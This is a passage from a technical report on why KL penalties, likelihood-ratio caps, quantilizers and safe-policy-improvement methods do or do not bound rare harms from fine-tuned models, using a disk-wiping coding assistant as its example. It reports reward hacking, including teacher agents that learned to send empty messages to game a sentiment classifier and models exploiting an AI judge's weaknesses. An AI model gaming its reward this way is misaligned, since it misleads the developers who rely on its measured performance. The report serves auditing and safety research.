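If p is one in a million and D is 5 nats, q can reach about 0.41, so the new model could wipe the disk about two times in five and still be within the limit. No tighter bound is possible from D and p alone, because a policy can reach this one by multiplying the probability of every disk-wiping answer by one factor and the probability of every other answer by a second, smaller factor.

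The bound is weak because the formula weights the logarithm of the increase by q itself, so a rare event can become far more probable at almost no cost. Even certainty costs only ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Much tighter limits also leave plenty of room:

| KL limit, in nats | Highest possible q when p is one in a million | Increase over the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0016 | 1,600 times |
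| 0.1 | 0.012 | 12,000 times |
| 1 | 0.095 | 95,000 times |
| 5 | 0.41 | 410,000 times |

The direction of the divergence matters too. If the developer limited KL(reference ‖ new) to 5 nats instead, q could reach 0.993. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the usual direction, with the new model first, heavily penalizes putting substantial probability where the reference puts little. That direction is the better choice for this purpose, but the heavy penalty applies only when the new model's probability is substantial.

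These are worst cases, and nothing pushes training toward them unless the reward favors wiping the disk. In the exact solution, the odds of wiping the disk grow by a factor of exp(advantage/β), where the advantage is how much more reward a disk-wiping answer earns than any other. Raising the probability of wiping the disk to 0.41 takes an advantage of about 13.5 × β, which is 1.35 when β is 0.1. A developer who relies on a KL limit therefore also relies on the reward model not making an error that large on an event that may be absent from its training data. Some reward models have heavy-tailed errors, meaning that very large ones are not vanishingly rare.

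### Capping the likelihood ratio

A likelihood-ratio cap of M requires that

π(y | x) ≤ M · π_ref(y | x) for every answer y

Adding up the capped probabilities of all the answers that wipe the disk gives q ≤ M × p. If the cap holds on every prompt, then R(new) ≤ M × R(baseline) for the same mix of prompts, which is the multiplicative guarantee. The developer doesn't need to define the harm in advance, because the same sum works for any set of answers. A cap of M also limits the KL divergence to at most ln M, but no KL limit above zero implies a useful cap on rare answers.

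Best-of-n sampling limits how much more likely an answer can become than it was under the reference. The system draws n answers from the reference, scores them with the reward model and outputs the highest-scoring one. It can output a disk-wiping answer only if at least one of the n draws is one. The probability of that is at most n × p, where p is the probability that a single draw is a disk-wiping answer. With n = 150 and p at one in a million, it stays below 0.00015, even if the reward model ranks wiping the disk above everything else.

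Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula researchers had long quoted as the divergence itself. If the reference has just two equally likely answers, for example, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For n = 150, the formula gives about 4.0 nats. A developer who knew only that a model was within 4.0 nats of its reference would have to allow for a disk-wiping probability of 0.34, more than 2,000 times the maximum under best-of-150.

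Closeness can also be measured by total variation distance or chi-squared divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of answers. Chi-squared divergence is the average, under the reference, of (likelihood ratio − 1)². Cho and colleagues use it for their worst-case bound on safety, and applying a step of their proof to the rare event itself gives q ≤ p + √(p × chi-squared). To compare the measures, the table uses the highest value of each that is possible for best-of-150, and shows what a developer who knew only that value could conclude about an event with p at one in a million.

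| Measure | Highest value for best-of-150 | Highest q that this value allows |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| KL divergence | 4.0 nats | 0.34 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 74 | 0.0086 |
| Likelihood ratio | 150 | 0.00015 |

Total variation protects least because it gives an additive guarantee, q ≤ p + distance, with the same margin for common and rare events. To hold q below 0.00015, the distance would have to be about 0.00015, and a model that close to its reference could hardly have improved at anything. A total variation limit also allows behavior that the reference never shows, which would make the KL divergence infinite. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) converts between the two measures using Pinsker's inequality, under which total variation is at most √(KL/2). This conversion loses information when used to bound a rare event, so a KL of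 0.01 nats gives a limit of about 0.07, where the direct calculation gave 0.0016.

Best-of-n can still improve answers a great deal under the cap. Beirami and colleagues show that the chance of its answer beating a fresh one from the reference, as judged by the reward model, is at most n/(n + 1), which is 99.3% for n = 150. This requires 150 times as much sampling. To avoid the extra sampling, developers may train a model to imitate best-of-n answers, but the imitation is only approximate and the cap no longer holds automatically. The cap also does not protect against common harms. If the reference misbehaves in 1% of its answers and the reward model scores those answers highly, best-of-150 will misbehave up to 78% of the time. Attackers exploit this by drawing many answers and keeping the most harmful one.

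### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer around the same kind of cap. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents it as a safer alternative to agents that maximize a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Its example is an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose utility function doesn't account for whether it causes a crash, and nobody can list everything else such a function leaves out.

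A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the reference model's. It ranks the actions by utility, keeps the best ones until they account for a fraction f of the base probability, and picks among these in proportion to their base probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/f times as probable as before. So for any cost that is never negative, known or unknown,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/f) × expected cost of the base distribution

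With f = 1/150, this is the same cap as for best-of-150. Taylor also proved that quantilizing achieves the most utility possible for a given cap on the likelihood ratio, as the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains. The advantage over best-of-n is small. With many possible answers and few ties, the quantilizer beats a fresh answer from the reference 99.7% of the time, compared with 99.3% for best-of-150. The quantilizer's KL divergence is higher, at 5.0 nats against 4.0, although the bound on rare harm is identical. A developer who compared the two methods by KL alone would wrongly conclude that the quantilizer offered weaker protection.

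Like any relative guarantee, this one is only as good as its baseline. When the baseline is a model that imitates people, the bound is misleading unless even the model's small probabilities are accurate.

### Why ordinary training does not enforce a cap

Popular training algorithms include a "clip" that resembles a likelihood-ratio cap, but it compares the model with its state just before each update, not with the original reference. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system by ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, explains the clip. With the usual setting of 0.2, an update can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.012, with no reward for raising it further. After ten such updates, the probability could be 0.062.

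The clip also applies to single tokens, and the tokens' probability ratios multiply over an answer. Even if training kept every token within 1% of the reference's probability, an answer of 1,000 tokens could become about 21,000 times as probable as under the reference. The ratios multiply further when an agent writes many answers during a task. For the guarantee to cover the whole task, the developer has to apply the cap to the whole task, with a value of M chosen in advance or from test data.

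### The dispute over dropping the KL penalty

Lambert describes a KL penalty against the reference model as the most popular way to restrain RLHF as of 2026. Disagreement about the penalty is mainly over its use in training models to reason, where a program can check the answers.

*DAPO* removed the penalty for diverging from the reference model. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving far from the initial model, but a model learning to write long chains of thought can diverge greatly from it, so the restriction is unnecessary. Instead of using a learned reward model, the system gives an answer 1 if it is correct and −1 otherwise. It brought a 32-billion-parameter base model to 50 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 30 for the ordinary method. The paper's breakdown of that gain covers five other techniques and gives no separate figure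 for removing the penalty.

The choice seems reasonable for this experiment because the reference was a base model without safety training, so there was little good behavior to preserve, and the reward was unlikely to score a wrong answer as right. Neither reason applies to a developer who starts from a model with a good safety record and trains it on work that a program cannot fully check. Without an anchor, that record no longer supports any claim about the new model, so the developer needs new evidence.

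*Scaling Up RL* kept a penalty with a very small coefficient, β = 0.0001. NVIDIA's researchers thought the argument for removing it often applied to base models, while theirs could already reason coherently. They found that the penalty stabilized training and kept the model from settling on a narrow set of answers too early. The report justifies the penalty by its effect on training quality and doesn't present it as a safety guarantee. As training went on, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the model learned less from each update, so they periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the model. In the experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), such resets worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time. But after a reset, the penalty no longer holds the model near the original reference.

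*APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison, training a small model that takes both images and text with and without the penalty. Without it, the model learned faster and did better on a test of visual mathematics for most of the run, but its performance later began to decline. It was also less stable and lost more of its general ability, as measured by general tests. The experiment measured forgetting rather than harm, but a model that forgets general skills may also lose safe behavior.

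Hong and colleagues then weakened the penalty on difficult problems. When 7 of 8 sampled answers are wrong, the one correct answer gets about 29% of the usual penalty. This helps the model learn solutions that the reference would rarely find, but it also holds the model less closely to the reference where it is moving into unfamiliar behavior.

### Anchoring only some prompts or some features

If the reference is itself unsafe on some prompts, keeping the model close to it preserves the behavior the developer wants to remove. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in GRPO, a method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. If all the sampled answers to a harmful request are unsafe, they earn equal rewards, so their relative scores are all zero. That leaves only the penalty for moving away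 from the reference, which pulls the model toward unsafe answers, and any bonus for variety, which spreads it over more kinds of unsafe answer.

Their method therefore applies the KL anchor only to harmless prompts, and on harmful ones also trains the model to imitate safe answers. For Qwen3-8B, an open model, the share of harmful responses on the HarmBench test fell from 35% to 4%. Removing the anchor from the full method raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.2% to 6.6%, so the anchor's main benefit was to keep the model helpful.

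With this choice, the developer can no longer claim that the model stays close to its reference on harmful prompts, and has to show safety there directly. The developer also has to sort prompts correctly. A request to free up disk space would count as harmless, but the coding assistant destroys files when it handles such requests, and anchoring it to the reference on them would help preserve that behavior.

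Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, anchor part of the model's internal activity instead of its answers. When they trained models without any constraint on problems the models generated themselves, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-4B refused fell from 99% to 70% after 500 steps, and two other models lost 23 and 24 percentage points. Cho and colleagues found in their tests that training on reasoning tasks left safety unchanged, but these drops suggest that their finding may not hold for other models and training methods.

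To stop refusal rates from falling during training, Liu and colleagues looked for internal features that make refusal more likely. They found a "safety circuit" made up of less than 2% of the features they examined. Switching it off in a small Llama model cut refusals from 96% to 49%, while interfering with the same number of random features had no systematic effect. Penalizing changes to this circuit kept refusal rates above 95% during training, and the models improved at reasoning about as much as they did without the penalty.

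They also prove that if the measured change in the circuit is at most ε, the average refusal probability changes by at most C√ε, where C is a constant that depends on the model and the circuit. This guarantee is additive, so it has the same weakness with rare events as total variation, and it covers only one behavior on one set of prompts. The Llama model still refused about half of the harmful requests with the circuit switched off, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute to refusal. There is also no reason to expect a circuit found through refusals to control whether an agent deletes files. The constraint can also make a model too cautious. At the strength they chose, refusals of harmless requests stayed below 18%, but 18% would be a high rate for a commercial product.

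### Signs that an anchor is not binding

A nonzero β in the training settings does not show that the anchor restrained anything. Any policy that does at least as well as the reference on the KL-anchored objective satisfies

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ (gain in average reward) / β

If rewards run from 0 to 1, a β of 0.1 guarantees a divergence of at most 10 nats, while a β of 0.0001 guarantees only that it is at most 10,000. Methods such as GRPO rescale the rewards, so these figures don't transfer exactly to NVIDIA's run. A coefficient large enough to steady training can still be far too small to limit a rare harm.

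The divergence the model reached is more informative than β. Lambert reports that researchers watch it closely during training, partly because a very large value can indicate a bug. A reviewer should ask for the divergence per complete answer, since 0.005 nats per token sounds negligible but adds up to 5 nats over 1,000 tokens. The highest values on individual prompts matter as well as the average.

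Varying β shows whether the anchor affects the failure that the developer cares about. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested β values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose rewards came from another language model acting as judge. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed that the trained models exploited the first judge's weaknesses to a similar degree at every value. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can follow a faulty reward but does not repair the reward.

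For rare harms, a developer can also check the likelihood ratio directly. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so the developer can take a list of destructive commands, place each in a realistic conversation, and compute its probability under the reference and the new model. This works even for commands too rare to appear in samples. If one of them has become 10,000 times as probable, the new model has broken a cap of 150 on the ratio, however small its average KL. Finding no violations is weaker evidence, because the check covers only the commands and conversations on the list.

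## Why closeness to the reference can fail to protect

A KL anchor keeps a new model close to its reference, but the developer usually trusts the careful people whose work the reference learned to imitate. A model can stay close to the reference and still do things those people never would. Even when the model stays as close as promised, that closeness can be of little value if training has raised the measured reward without making the model more useful.

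### An imitator is not the policy it imitates

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality: if two towns each lie within 10 km of a third, they are at most 20 km apart. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, point out that KL divergence does not. Suppose that a group of trusted programmers never wipe a user's disk. A model trained to imitate them has seen only a sample of their work, and it gives wiping the disk a probability of 0.5%. Then

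KL(trusted ‖ imitator) = ln(1/0.995) ≈ 0.005 nats

If the new model is an exact copy of the imitator, then KL(new ‖ imitator) = 0. KL(trusted ‖ imitator) is also tiny, but KL(new ‖ trusted) is infinite because the new model sometimes does things the programmers never do.

Imitation training reduces KL(trusted ‖ imitator). This heavily penalizes an imitator that gives almost no probability to something people do, but hardly penalizes one that gives a little probability to things they never do. During reward training, the anchor limits KL(new ‖ imitator). Neither step limits KL(new ‖ trusted), so reward training can increase the probability of things people never do. With an anchor of 5 nats, a probability of 0.5% could rise to about 97%.

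### Little constraint in novel situations

Cohen and colleagues use an ideal imitator, ξ, to test whether better imitation with more data would leave almost no remainder. ξ gives every computable model of the trusted people's behavior a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the model's program in bits, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the people.

Let E be an event that has never happened before and now happens. Let v be any expected utility below the highest the agent could achieve from then on. The theorem states that some policy π achieves more than v and satisfies

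KL(π ‖ ξ) < [K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d] / ln 2

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the expression in brackets. U is the utility function that the agent maximizes, h is the history so far, and ξ(h) is the probability the imitator assigned to that history. The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The bound is small if E and U are simple, and U is very simple for an agent that just adds up its rewards.

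The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of time. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

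The proof works by constructing rival explanations of the data:

1. Take any program that the imitator considers a possible description of the trusted people.
2. Write a variant that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a near-optimal policy for U and follows it. The extra code takes Δ bits, where Δ is the sum in the square brackets, so the variant has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's prior weight.
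3. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favor the original.
4. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives a share of at least 2^(−Δ) to the possibility that people will now maximize U. A policy that does so costs at most Δ · ln 2 nats, less than half of what the theorem allows.

If Δ were 20 bits, the share would be about one in a million, and the divergence would be 13.9 nats over the agent's whole remaining life, since only the switch adds to it. The imitator on its own would almost never behave this way, so tests of the reference would probably reveal nothing wrong. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the divergence would be 693 nats, but a model that averages 0.005 nats per token reaches even this total in about 139,000 tokens.

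A likelihood-ratio cap on the agent's whole future would protect better if the imitator assigns the switch a very small probability. The proof gives only a lower bound of 2^(−Δ) on this probability, so the actual value may be higher.

### An agent that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for this pattern in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. Their agent played a teacher in a chat, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student and served as the reference. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward.

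An ordinary per-token penalty was hard to tune. The agent either ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy or never learned much. The researchers therefore built the agent so that its divergence over a whole 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed limit. They trained four agents with a limit of 10 nats and three with a limit of 20, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

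The agents learned to send empty messages. The student tended to reply with an empty message too, which the classifier scored as a neutral 0.5. The agents used most of their budget to establish the silence in the first few turns, and continuing it then used almost none. With 20 nats, they also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and so earned more reward. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the unmodified model over the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time.

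With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always show a behavior that the reference shows in only one of 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that a human teacher would keep answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 comparable conversations. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the divergence per token fell, yet the 10-nat agents sent empty messages about as often and the 20-nat agents sent them more often.

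The experiment supports only part of the theory. In it, an agent steered an imitator into silence, a simple pattern that people would not follow, while staying close to the reference. This does not show that reward-maximizing behavior is simple in general, because silence would be simple whatever the reward. The harm was also slight, amounting to a rude teacher.

The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that nobody can build. A real one may wrongly rule out some behaviors, which would accidentally make staying close to it safer, or give them more probability than the ideal imitator would. The theorem also shows only that a dangerous policy exists within the limit, and an agent would still have to find it. Cohen and colleagues judged the systems of 2024 too weak to show the exact failure, but this protection shrinks as agents improve. Even so, the theorem undermines the argument that a model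 won't do something because it stays close to a reference trained on people who never did it.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to fix this by changing the reference. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks a human for help.

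Suppose there are two plausible models of what the programmers do when a disk is full:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress old logs | 90% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Move files elsewhere | 10% | 15% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Delete files | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 10% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weighted the models equally would delete files 2.5% of the time, which an agent could exploit, while the cautious imitator never deletes them. If the true policy is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do, so KL(new ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(new ‖ trusted). A limit on divergence from the cautious imitator therefore also limits divergence from the people.

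Requests for help become rarer over time. The sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, so the system can't keep asking in 1% of situations forever. But requests could be very frequent early on. A program that describes a skilled person would be long and start with almost none of the total weight, so the set must include models with a tiny share of the weight to contain the true policy with high confidence. The researchers also left open how to approximate the method in practice. They suggest that an ensemble of models may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

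### When reward errors have heavy tails

Even a perfectly trustworthy reference does not prevent the other failure, which comes from the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true usefulness and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows

When errors have a heavy tail, the chance of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows. Power laws have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

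If the measured reward of the reference's answers is heavy-tailed, then no matter how high the target reward or how small the KL limit, some policy reaches the target within the limit. It does so by producing answers with enormous errors on rare occasions. In the table, the new policy raises the chance of an error above a threshold T to 10/T and otherwise behaves like the reference. The power law is P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1, and the exponential is P(X > x) = e^(−x).

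| Tail of the error | Threshold T | Answers above T | Gain in average reward | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Power law | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| Exponential | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Exponential | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10.0 |

If errors follow a power law, rarer and larger errors can bring the same gain with almost no KL divergence from the reference, whereas with an exponential tail the divergence stays near 10 nats.

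If usefulness itself has light tails, average usefulness returns to the reference's level as the KL divergence approaches zero. The measured reward can then grow without limit while the model becomes no more useful than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The relative guarantee can still hold despite this failure. In the second row, only about one answer in 100,000 changes, so no rate of harm can rise by more than that. A developer could truthfully report that the new model is about as safe as the reference, but would be wrong to report the improvement that the reward shows. The multiplicative form of the guarantee is less reassuring, because the reference gave answers with such errors a probability of only 10^(−18).

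Kwa and colleagues then examined the reward distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for the token sequences Starling would score highest. Producing the best one in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. On this evidence, catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical danger for Starling, although a stronger search might find larger errors. Both models are also old and small, and newer reward sources could have heavier tails.

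Light tails are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty increases usefulness without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, but in practice the errors probably depend on usefulness. In one of their counterexamples, mediocre answers receive noisy scores and all other answers receive accurate ones. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of usefulness. Yet selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields mediocre answers, because only they can be overrated.

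A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but clipping the reward to bound it can introduce a different error. If clipping gave a stock-trading agent the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one, the agent would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### Stricter measures of closeness

Chi-squared divergence penalizes the likelihood ratio itself, whereas KL penalizes only its logarithm. In the power-law example, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises the chi-squared divergence from 100,000 to 100 million. A chi-squared limit would therefore prevent this exploit if the error has finite variance. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related result for Rényi divergences, a family that includes close relatives of both KL and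 chi-squared. A fixed limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 rules out unbounded reward inflation for sub-Weibull tails, which include some heavy tails but not power laws.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply chi-squared divergence to models trained directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Their method changes one line of a standard algorithm, and they prove that the resulting model is never much worse than the reference. This relative guarantee concerns average reward under a model of human preferences, so it does not bound rare harms.

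Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a bound that a developer could in principle calculate. Let r be the correlation between measured and true reward over the situations and actions that the reference encounters. Then

true gain ≥ (measured gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

where both gains are in standard deviations under the reference and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. If r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a measured gain of 0.6 is just enough to certify that the new policy is no worse, and a measured gain of 0.9 certifies a true gain of at least 0.375.

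The divergence in this bound compares how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. For agents, comparing only the actions chosen in each situation can miss large differences in where the policies end up, because small changes in behavior can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference's actions while its patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no measure based on actions alone can give a lower bound on true gain. For single chatbot replies, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent.

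In the diabetes simulation, the reference had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands, higher is better), and training without an anchor to it gave −599. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, while a KL penalty on situations and actions together gave −48.9. Replacing KL with chi-squared in the second penalty improved the reward only to −47.6, so the choice of what to compare mattered far more than the choice of divergence. In the language-model experiment, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a small difference given the variation between runs.

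Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tighten the bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. In the example with a measured gain of 0.9, their bound certifies 0.46 instead of 0.375, though the break-even point is still 0.6. They also found that policies trained with the method from *Correlated Proxies* still visited situations that the reference never did, where neither bound applies. The network that estimated the divergence had received too little training to detect this, and more training reduced the problem.

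Both bounds require a value for r, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues chose 0.4 for their language model by trial and error. At that value, the measured gain must be at least 92% of the largest gain possible at the given divergence to guarantee anything.

Limiting total variation instead would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize the flawed reward become more probable, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself.

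Some methods improve training without measuring distance from a reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that flawed rewards often have sharp peaks, and penalizes steep gradients to keep training away from those peaks. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics with a language model as the judge, its accuracy on the GSM8K test was 1.9% with no regularization, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. This is good evidence that the gradient penalty improves training, but it doesn't show that the new model is close to a safe predecessor. The paper also warns that the method could favor a reward peak that is flat but wrong.

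Ono and colleagues give less weight to answers whose scores could easily switch from above average to below. On a summarization task, this raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 21% to 60% at the same KL coefficient. With a coefficient ten times smaller, quality collapsed with or without their method, so the method still needed a strong enough KL penalty.

### Warning signs for an auditor

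The clearest sign of trouble is a widening gap between the training reward and an independent score. In the summarization runs by Ono and colleagues, quality under the standard method peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats and then fell, while the training reward kept rising. An auditor can also test the reward model on pairs of the new model's own answers. In those runs, the reward model's accuracy fell toward 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

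The distribution of rewards can reveal problems that the average hides. If leaving out the highest-scoring 1% of answers removes most of the gain, the model may be exploiting a few extreme errors. Divergence is also worth checking turn by turn. The silent teachers produced a burst of divergence in the first few turns and almost none afterward, along with short or repetitive answers. The gradient norm is worth logging because it rose when reward hacking began in the GSM8K experiments, but a steady norm is weak evidence against hacking if the reward can be flat and wrong.

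A policy can have a large KL divergence from the reference without reward hacking. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, and found that policies trained on it resisted reward hacking without a KL penalty.

A small divergence is reassuring only where the reference behaves well. An auditor comparing the two models' probabilities of destructive commands should therefore include situations missing from the demonstrations, such as an unfamiliar tool or error message. If the reference gives wiping the disk a probability of one in a million in familiar settings but one in a thousand in unfamiliar ones, a 5-nat limit on divergence allows the new model's probability to reach 41% in the familiar settings and 80% in the unfamiliar ones.

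## Proving from data that a new policy is no worse

A developer who cannot rely on closeness to the baseline may still have the baseline's record: what it did, in which situations, and what happened next. In safe policy improvement, the developer uses that record to choose a new policy and to prove, before running it, that it will do no worse than the baseline. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, write the goal as

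P( ρ(new) ≥ ρ(baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ρ is a policy's expected total reward, ζ is the margin, and δ is the probability that an unrepresentative dataset leads to a wrong conclusion. With δ = 0.05, the method may return a policy that violates the margin for at most 5% of the datasets the baseline could have produced. If the data don't support any change, a cautious method returns the baseline.

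### How large a change one update can make

Kakade and Langford proved an early bound of this kind in 2002, for new policies that follow the old one most of the time and a different one the rest. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended it to any pair of policies. Both results use the advantage of an action, which is the extra total reward from taking that action once and then returning to the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. Choosing high-advantage actions more often ought to help. But the developer has estimated the advantages in the states that the old policy reaches, and the new policy will reach different ones. The bound allows for this:

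ρ(new) ≥ predicted ρ(new) − [4εγ / (1 − γ)²] · α²

The prediction starts from the old policy's performance and adds the advantages of the new policy's actions in the states the old policy visits. Here α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, ε is the size of the largest advantage, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces a reward's value with each step of delay.

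The penalty grows with the square of the change because the prediction goes wrong only if the new policy has already acted differently from the old one and then does so again. The first condition has a probability of at most α × t by step t, and the second contributes another factor of α. Halving the change therefore halves the predicted gain but quarters the penalty, so a small enough step toward better actions is certain to help.

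The step may have to be tiny. With γ = 0.99 and advantages of up to 1, the constant in brackets is 4 × 0.99 / 0.01², or 39,600, so α must stay below about 0.0016 to keep the penalty below 0.1. With that limit, if the coding assistant asks the user 90% of the time when a disk is full, one update could lower that only to 89.84%. The largest improvement the bound could guarantee in one update is about 0.25 units of reward, at an α of about 0.0025.

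In the theoretical algorithm, each update maximizes the prediction minus a penalty, so no policy is worse than the one before. This guarantee assumes that the developer knows the advantages exactly. Schulman and colleagues explain that the penalty would make the steps very small, so their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces it with a limit on KL divergence. Limiting the divergence in every state would impose too many constraints, so TRPO limits the average over states. The proof no longer applies after these changes, although TRPO usually kept improving in their tests on simulated robots and Atari games. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a weaker guarantee, a bound on how much performance one update can lose when the average divergence is limited.

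Later methods have moved further from the theory. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) reports that a fixed penalty coefficient is not enough to reproduce TRPO's steady improvement. According to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), PPO's clip does not define a formal trust region (a region the update may not leave), though a different theory does give PPO improvement guarantees. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), on language models trained on checkable answers, cites the guarantee stated for the largest divergence over all prompts but limits the average divergence instead. A developer who trains a successor with a trust-region method therefore still has to show that the successor is no worse than the baseline.

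### Reweighting the old log

The bound above uses only the distance between the policies. A log supports a sharper estimate, because the developer can compute how likely each policy was to take every recorded action. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the standard identity

R(new) = average over the baseline's actions of [ new(a | x) / baseline(a | x) ] · h(x, a)

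where h is the harm from action a in situation x. This is importance weighting: an action that the new policy takes twice as often counts double. Suppose the coding assistant's log contains 1,000 cases of a full disk.

| Action | Baseline's probability | New policy's probability | Weight | Times logged | Harmful cases | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 80% | 68% | 0.85 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
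| Compress old logs | 15% | 30% | 2 | 150 | 2 | 4 |
| Delete files | 5% | 2% | 0.4 | 50 | 5 | 2 |

The baseline did harm in 7 of 1,000 cases. The new policy has not been run, but its estimated rate is 6 in 1,000. The evidence is weak, because one more harmful compression in the log would have put both policies at 8 in 1,000.

The estimate is far less reliable for long tasks because the weights multiply. In this example, the average squared weight is about 1.19 for one decision and about 26 million for a task with 100 independent decisions of the same kind. By the usual measure of effective sample size, a log of a million such tasks would give the developer less information than one task run by the new policy. Simão and colleagues note that the variance of these estimates grows exponentially with the length of the task.

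A family of methods called High Confidence Policy Improvement turns estimates of a new policy's performance into guarantees by adding a statistical safety margin. Simão and colleagues find a weakness in each version they discuss. One tends to be too cautious, another assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution, which is false for small datasets, and a third tends to be too optimistic.

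### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids multiplying weights. It works as follows:

1. Count how often the baseline took each action in each state.
2. Use the records to estimate what each action leads to and what reward it brings.
3. Choose a threshold N, and mark every state-action pair with fewer than N records as uncertain.
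4. Find the policy that earns the most reward in the estimated environment, while giving every uncertain action exactly the baseline's probability.

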